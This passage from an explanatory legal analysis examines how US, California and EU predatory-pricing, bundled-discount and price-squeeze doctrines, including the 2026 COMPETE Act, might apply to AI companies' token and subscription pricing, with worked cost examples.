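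The leading modern case is *Bay Guardian v. New Times Media* (2010), a dispute between two free weekly newspapers in San Francisco. The Bay Guardian accused the SF Weekly of selling advertisements below cost and won about $16 million. The California Court of Appeal held that the Bay Guardian did not have to show that the SF Weekly could recoup its losses, and the California Supreme Court let the decision stand, according to Crowell & Moring's *California's Predatory Pricing Law Differs From Federal Counterpart*.

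The ruling alarmed lawyers who advise businesses. Arnold & Porter's *Strict Liability for Below-Cost Pricing in Calif* (2010) predicted that plaintiffs would call it "near-strict liability" and noted the risk of treble damages. Morgan Lewis' *Competitive Hyperbole Leads to Treble Damages* (2010) objected that a jury could infer an unlawful purpose from documents expressing "everyday competitive aspirations". That objection has some force for AI companies, whose executives often talk about beating competitors. A court would need to distinguish a wish to win customers from a plan to make a particular competitor fail.

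Ballard, in *Why aren't there more California below-cost pricing cases?*, notes that cases under the Act are rare, even though it is perhaps the broadest law of its kind in the country. The California Law Revision Commission, in *Antitrust Law: Single Firm Conduct* (2026), attributes this partly to the Act's complicated limits and defences. An AI competitor would also have to prove how much business it lost because of low prices rather than because customers preferred another model. Even so, the Act is probably the competitor's best route, especially if the defendant's documents name it as a target.

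### Why the Act did not stop Uber

Taxi companies and owners of taxi permits sued Uber under the Act in 2017, alleging that it set fares below average total cost to eliminate traditional taxis. Their case failed because the Act exempts services that a public utility corporation sells at rates "established under the jurisdiction of" the state's Public Utilities Commission. Uber counted as a public utility corporation because it was a transport company open to the public. The exemption applied even though the Commission had never used its power to set Uber's fares.

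The taxi companies argued that the exemption applied only once the Commission had set a fare. In *Uber Technologies Pricing Cases* (2020), the California Court of Appeal held that the Commission's power to set fares was enough. It reasoned that the Commission can consider competition when it regulates transport companies, and that the taxi companies' reading would have changed the exemption's words "under the jurisdiction of" to "by". The court also relied on a 1977 case about a city-run bus service in Merced. The earlier court had applied a parallel exemption for publicly owned utilities by asking whether the Commission could have set the fares of a private company running the same service.

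Federal judges had already reached the same conclusion. In January 2020, Judge Spero dismissed Sidecar's claim under the Act and did not allow Sidecar to refile it, though the same order let Sidecar amend its Sherman Act claims.

The exemption would not help an AI company, because the Public Utilities Commission has no general power to set token prices. A company that sells access to a model isn't a public utility merely because it bills by the metered unit, as an electricity company does. But if the legislature gave the Commission power over token prices, the reasoning in Uber's case would exempt AI companies even if the Commission never set a price.

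### Discounts across several products

A company can shut out a rival without losing money by bundling discounts on a product they both sell with discounts on products the rival doesn't sell. The Third Circuit considered such discounts in *LePage's v. 3M* (2003). 3M, the maker of Scotch tape, had more than 90% of the American transparent tape market. It paid rebates to retailers that met purchasing targets across several product lines, from health care to home improvement. LePage's sold little besides tape, so to win a retailer's tape orders it had to make up for the rebates the retailer would lose on everything else. The court upheld a verdict for LePage's, worth about $68 million after trebling, although LePage's had not shown that 3M priced below cost.

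In *Cascade Health Solutions v. PeaceHealth* (2008), the Ninth Circuit declined to follow that decision because its standard could penalize a discount that hurt only a less efficient rival. PeaceHealth, a hospital group in Oregon, gave insurers larger discounts if they used it for all their patients' care, including complex treatments that a smaller nearby hospital didn't offer. The court required the plaintiff to subtract the whole discount from the price of the product on which the two companies compete. The discount can be unlawful only if the remaining price is below the seller's average variable cost for that product.

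Suppose a company sells office software for $30 a month per employee and an AI assistant for $20, or both for $38. The company spends $12 a month to serve the assistant and $5 to serve the office software.

| | Monthly amount per employee |
|---|---|
| Price of both products bought separately | $50 |
| Bundle price | $38 |
| Total discount | $12 |
| Assistant's price after the whole discount | $8 |
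| Assistant's variable cost | $12 |
| Profit on the bundle | $21 |

The assistant fails the test by $4, even though the bundle is very profitable. A customer that already needs the office software pays only $8 more to add the assistant, so a rival with the same costs would lose $4 a month on each employee by matching that price. If the bundle cost $44 instead, the assistant's price after the discount would be $14, and the Ninth Circuit would allow it. In the Third Circuit, the plaintiff could try to rely on *LePage's*. That court has since read the decision narrowly but has not overruled it, and the circuit includes Delaware, where many AI companies are incorporated.

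The Ninth Circuit did not require proof of recoupment, because a seller that profits on the bundle may have no losses to recover. The plaintiff still has to prove the other elements of monopolization or attempted monopolization, so a seller that dominates office software but has a small share of AI assistants could defeat the claim.

The parties would also dispute the assistant's cost, because a bundle gives it to employees who rarely use it. If serving the average employee in the bundle cost $5 instead of $12, a price of $8 would pass the cost test. A plaintiff would need records of how much employees used the assistant when their company bought it for everyone.

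Loyalty discounts, such as Anthropic's lower rates for multi-year commitments, can also be a problem if a rival seeking part of a committed customer's work has to compensate the customer for losing the lower rate on the rest. Hemphill and Weiser argue that courts should not apply the price-cost test to loyalty discounts, because these discounts are more complicated than simple price cuts and condemning them is less likely to discourage ordinary price competition.

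### When a supplier undercuts its own customer

Companies that make coding tools often buy tokens from model developers that sell competing tools. Suppose a developer charges a tool company $20 for the tokens a typical programmer uses in a month, and running the tool costs another $4. The tool company has to charge $24 a month to break even. The developer sells its own tool for $18 a month. It spends $8 on serving the tokens and $4 on running the tool, so it earns $6 a month on each programmer.

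The Supreme Court left little of the price squeeze as a separate antitrust claim in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009). AT&T sold high-speed internet connections to independent providers and also sold internet service directly to the public. The providers alleged a price squeeze, meaning that AT&T's wholesale price was too high and its retail price too low for them to survive. The Court considered the two prices separately. AT&T had no duty under antitrust law to sell to the providers, so it could charge them a high wholesale price, and its retail price was lawful unless it was predatory.

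Some outside groups had urged the Court to ask whether AT&T's retail business could make a profit if it paid the wholesale price. In the coding example, the developer's own tool would fail that test by $6. The Court rejected the test because it found no basis for it in American antitrust law. The tool company would therefore have to show that the developer's tool sold for less than its $12 cost and that the developer would probably recoup the loss.

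A tool company that pays API rates may complain that it can't match a model developer's flat subscription price. Under *linkLine*, the gap between those two prices does not by itself prove an antitrust violation. The plaintiff would need to show that the subscription is priced below the developer's cost of serving subscribers.

The result could be different if the developer had a duty to supply the tool company. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court found a violation after a ski resort owner stopped offering a joint lift ticket with a neighbouring resort and refused to sell that resort tickets that others could buy. The Law Revision Commission explains that later courts often treated those facts as requirements. OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor, which it later reversed, met one of those requirements because the companies had done business before. A plaintiff would also have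 to show that the developer gave up profitable sales to weaken a competitor, without a good reason for doing so.

### Section 5 of the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair methods of competition". Only the FTC can enforce it, usually by seeking an order to stop the conduct, and injured competitors get no damages. The Supreme Court has held that section 5 can reach conduct the Sherman Act does not, so the FTC could argue that it need not prove recoupment. The FTC could also use section 5 against companies that keep prices high together without an agreement. Under *Rebel Oil*, section 2 of the Sherman Act does not cover that conduct.

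The main precedent is unfavorable to that second use. In 1984 the Second Circuit threw out an FTC order against four makers of gasoline additives that had independently adopted similar pricing practices. The court required evidence of anticompetitive intent or of the absence of a legitimate business reason.

In 2015 the FTC adopted principles that tied section 5 closely to ordinary antitrust analysis, but it withdrew them in 2021. Under its much broader policy statement of November 2022, conduct can violate section 5 if it is coercive, predatory or similarly unfair and tends to harm competition, and the agency does not always have to prove market power or actual harm. Christine Wilson, the only Republican commissioner at the time, voted against the statement. Republicans have controlled the agency since 2025, and the statement does not bind the courts, so the FTC seems unlikely to bring a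 case over cheap tokens without evidence of recoupment.

### California's COMPETE Act and the proposals in Congress

In 2026, California came close to dropping the recoupment requirement for claims against monopolies. Its main antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, covered only combinations of two or more persons. In March, the Law Revision Commission, which advises the legislature, recommended extending the act to single companies and not requiring proof of below-cost prices or likely recoupment.

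The Commission argued that these requirements reflected an outdated belief that predation was irrational, and that they protected almost any price for digital products with very low marginal costs. The second argument is weaker for tokens than for software, because serving each token costs money.

The legislature dropped the proposed language. The International Center for Law & Economics objected in *The COMPETE Act's Antitrust Overreach* (2026) that an earlier version discarded federal standards and offered "no workable substitute". The California Chamber of Commerce also campaigned against the bill. The version Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, prohibits monopolization and attempted monopolization but doesn't mention recoupment (CalMatters, *AB 1776*, 2026). Only the Attorney General and district attorneys can sue under the new provision, and they must prove "substantial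 market power", which the Act doesn't define.

Courts will have to decide whether the recoupment requirement applies under the Act, which describes federal decisions as "at most instructive". Skadden's *Proposed Broad California Antitrust Legislation Moves Toward Full Senate Vote* (2026) noted that late amendments could let California judges give those decisions more weight, partly because the amendments removed a ban on dismissing claims based on federal law. Morrison Foerster's *California Redefines “Monopolization”* (2026) says California may still diverge from federal law on predatory pricing. A defendant would argue that the legislature considered removing the recoupment requirement and chose not to. Prosecutors would answer that the legislature didn't write the requirement into the Act either, and that California courts had already rejected it under the Unfair Practices Act.

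The Act also uses a different order of proof. Prosecutors must first show an anticompetitive purpose or effect, and the company can then justify its conduct. If it does, prosecutors can still win by showing that the company could have achieved the same benefits in a less restrictive way. This last step is poorly suited to price cuts, because the obvious alternative to a large cut is a smaller one. If an AI company said it cut prices because customers were complaining about their bills, the court would have to decide how large a cut would have been enough.

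The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and is not retroactive, so it will not cover the price cuts of 2026 unless the low prices continue. The American Economic Liberties Project, a group that favours stronger antitrust enforcement, complained in *COMPETE Act Passes California Legislature Stripped of Its Teeth* (2026) that Californians would have "almost no way to use it". That is largely right for private competitors, but prosecutors have money to bring cases. The state budget includes about $14.3 million for antitrust enforcement, according to Paul, Weiss' *Proposed Expansion of California's Cartwright Act Passes Senate* (2026).

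In Congress, Senate bill 130, which Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in 2025, contains a similar list of things a plaintiff would not have to prove, including recoupment. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

### What the European rule would change

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position. Since the *AKZO* judgment of 1991, European courts have presumed that a dominant company's price below average variable cost is abusive. A price between that level and average total cost is abusive if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor.

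The European Commission fined Wanadoo, a subsidiary of France Télécom, €10.35 million for selling high-speed internet access below cost in 2001 and 2002, when the French market was new and growing. Wanadoo's market share had risen from 46% to 72%. Wanadoo argued that it could not have recouped its losses because competitors could enter easily. In 2009 the Court of Justice held that the Commission did not have to prove recoupment, though evidence about it could still be relevant.

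European and US law differ on the cost test as well as on recoupment. The earlier token price of $1.50 was above average variable cost ($1.25) but below average total cost. In Europe, a dominant company would break the law by charging that price as part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. In the Ninth Circuit, a claim against the same price would fail the cost test before the court reached recoupment.

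A price of $1.00 is below cost under both American and European law, so it isolates the effect of the recoupment requirement. If costs were falling as fast as in the earlier recoupment example, an American court would probably dismiss the claim because the seller couldn't realistically recover its losses. A European authority could still fine a dominant seller, even if it never recovered them.

European law also treats the coding tool differently from US law. In *TeliaSonera* (2011), the Court of Justice accepted a price squeeze as an abuse in its own right. The usual test, which the US Supreme Court rejected in *linkLine*, is whether the dominant company's own retail business could cover its costs if it paid the wholesale price. The developer's tool, priced at $18 a month, would fail this test.

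Europe's rule applies only to companies that are already dominant. If Congress dropped the recoupment requirement and changed nothing else, a plaintiff alleging attempted monopolization would still have to prove a dangerous probability of monopoly power. Hemphill and Weiser observe that courts examine much the same evidence for recoupment as for market power. A claim against OpenAI over its 2026 price cuts would therefore still fail if Anthropic and Google could expand when prices rose. The change would matter more in a case about a consumer chatbot with a large, lasting share of the market, because the plaintiff would no longer have to calculate how high the chatbot's price would go or how long it would stay there.
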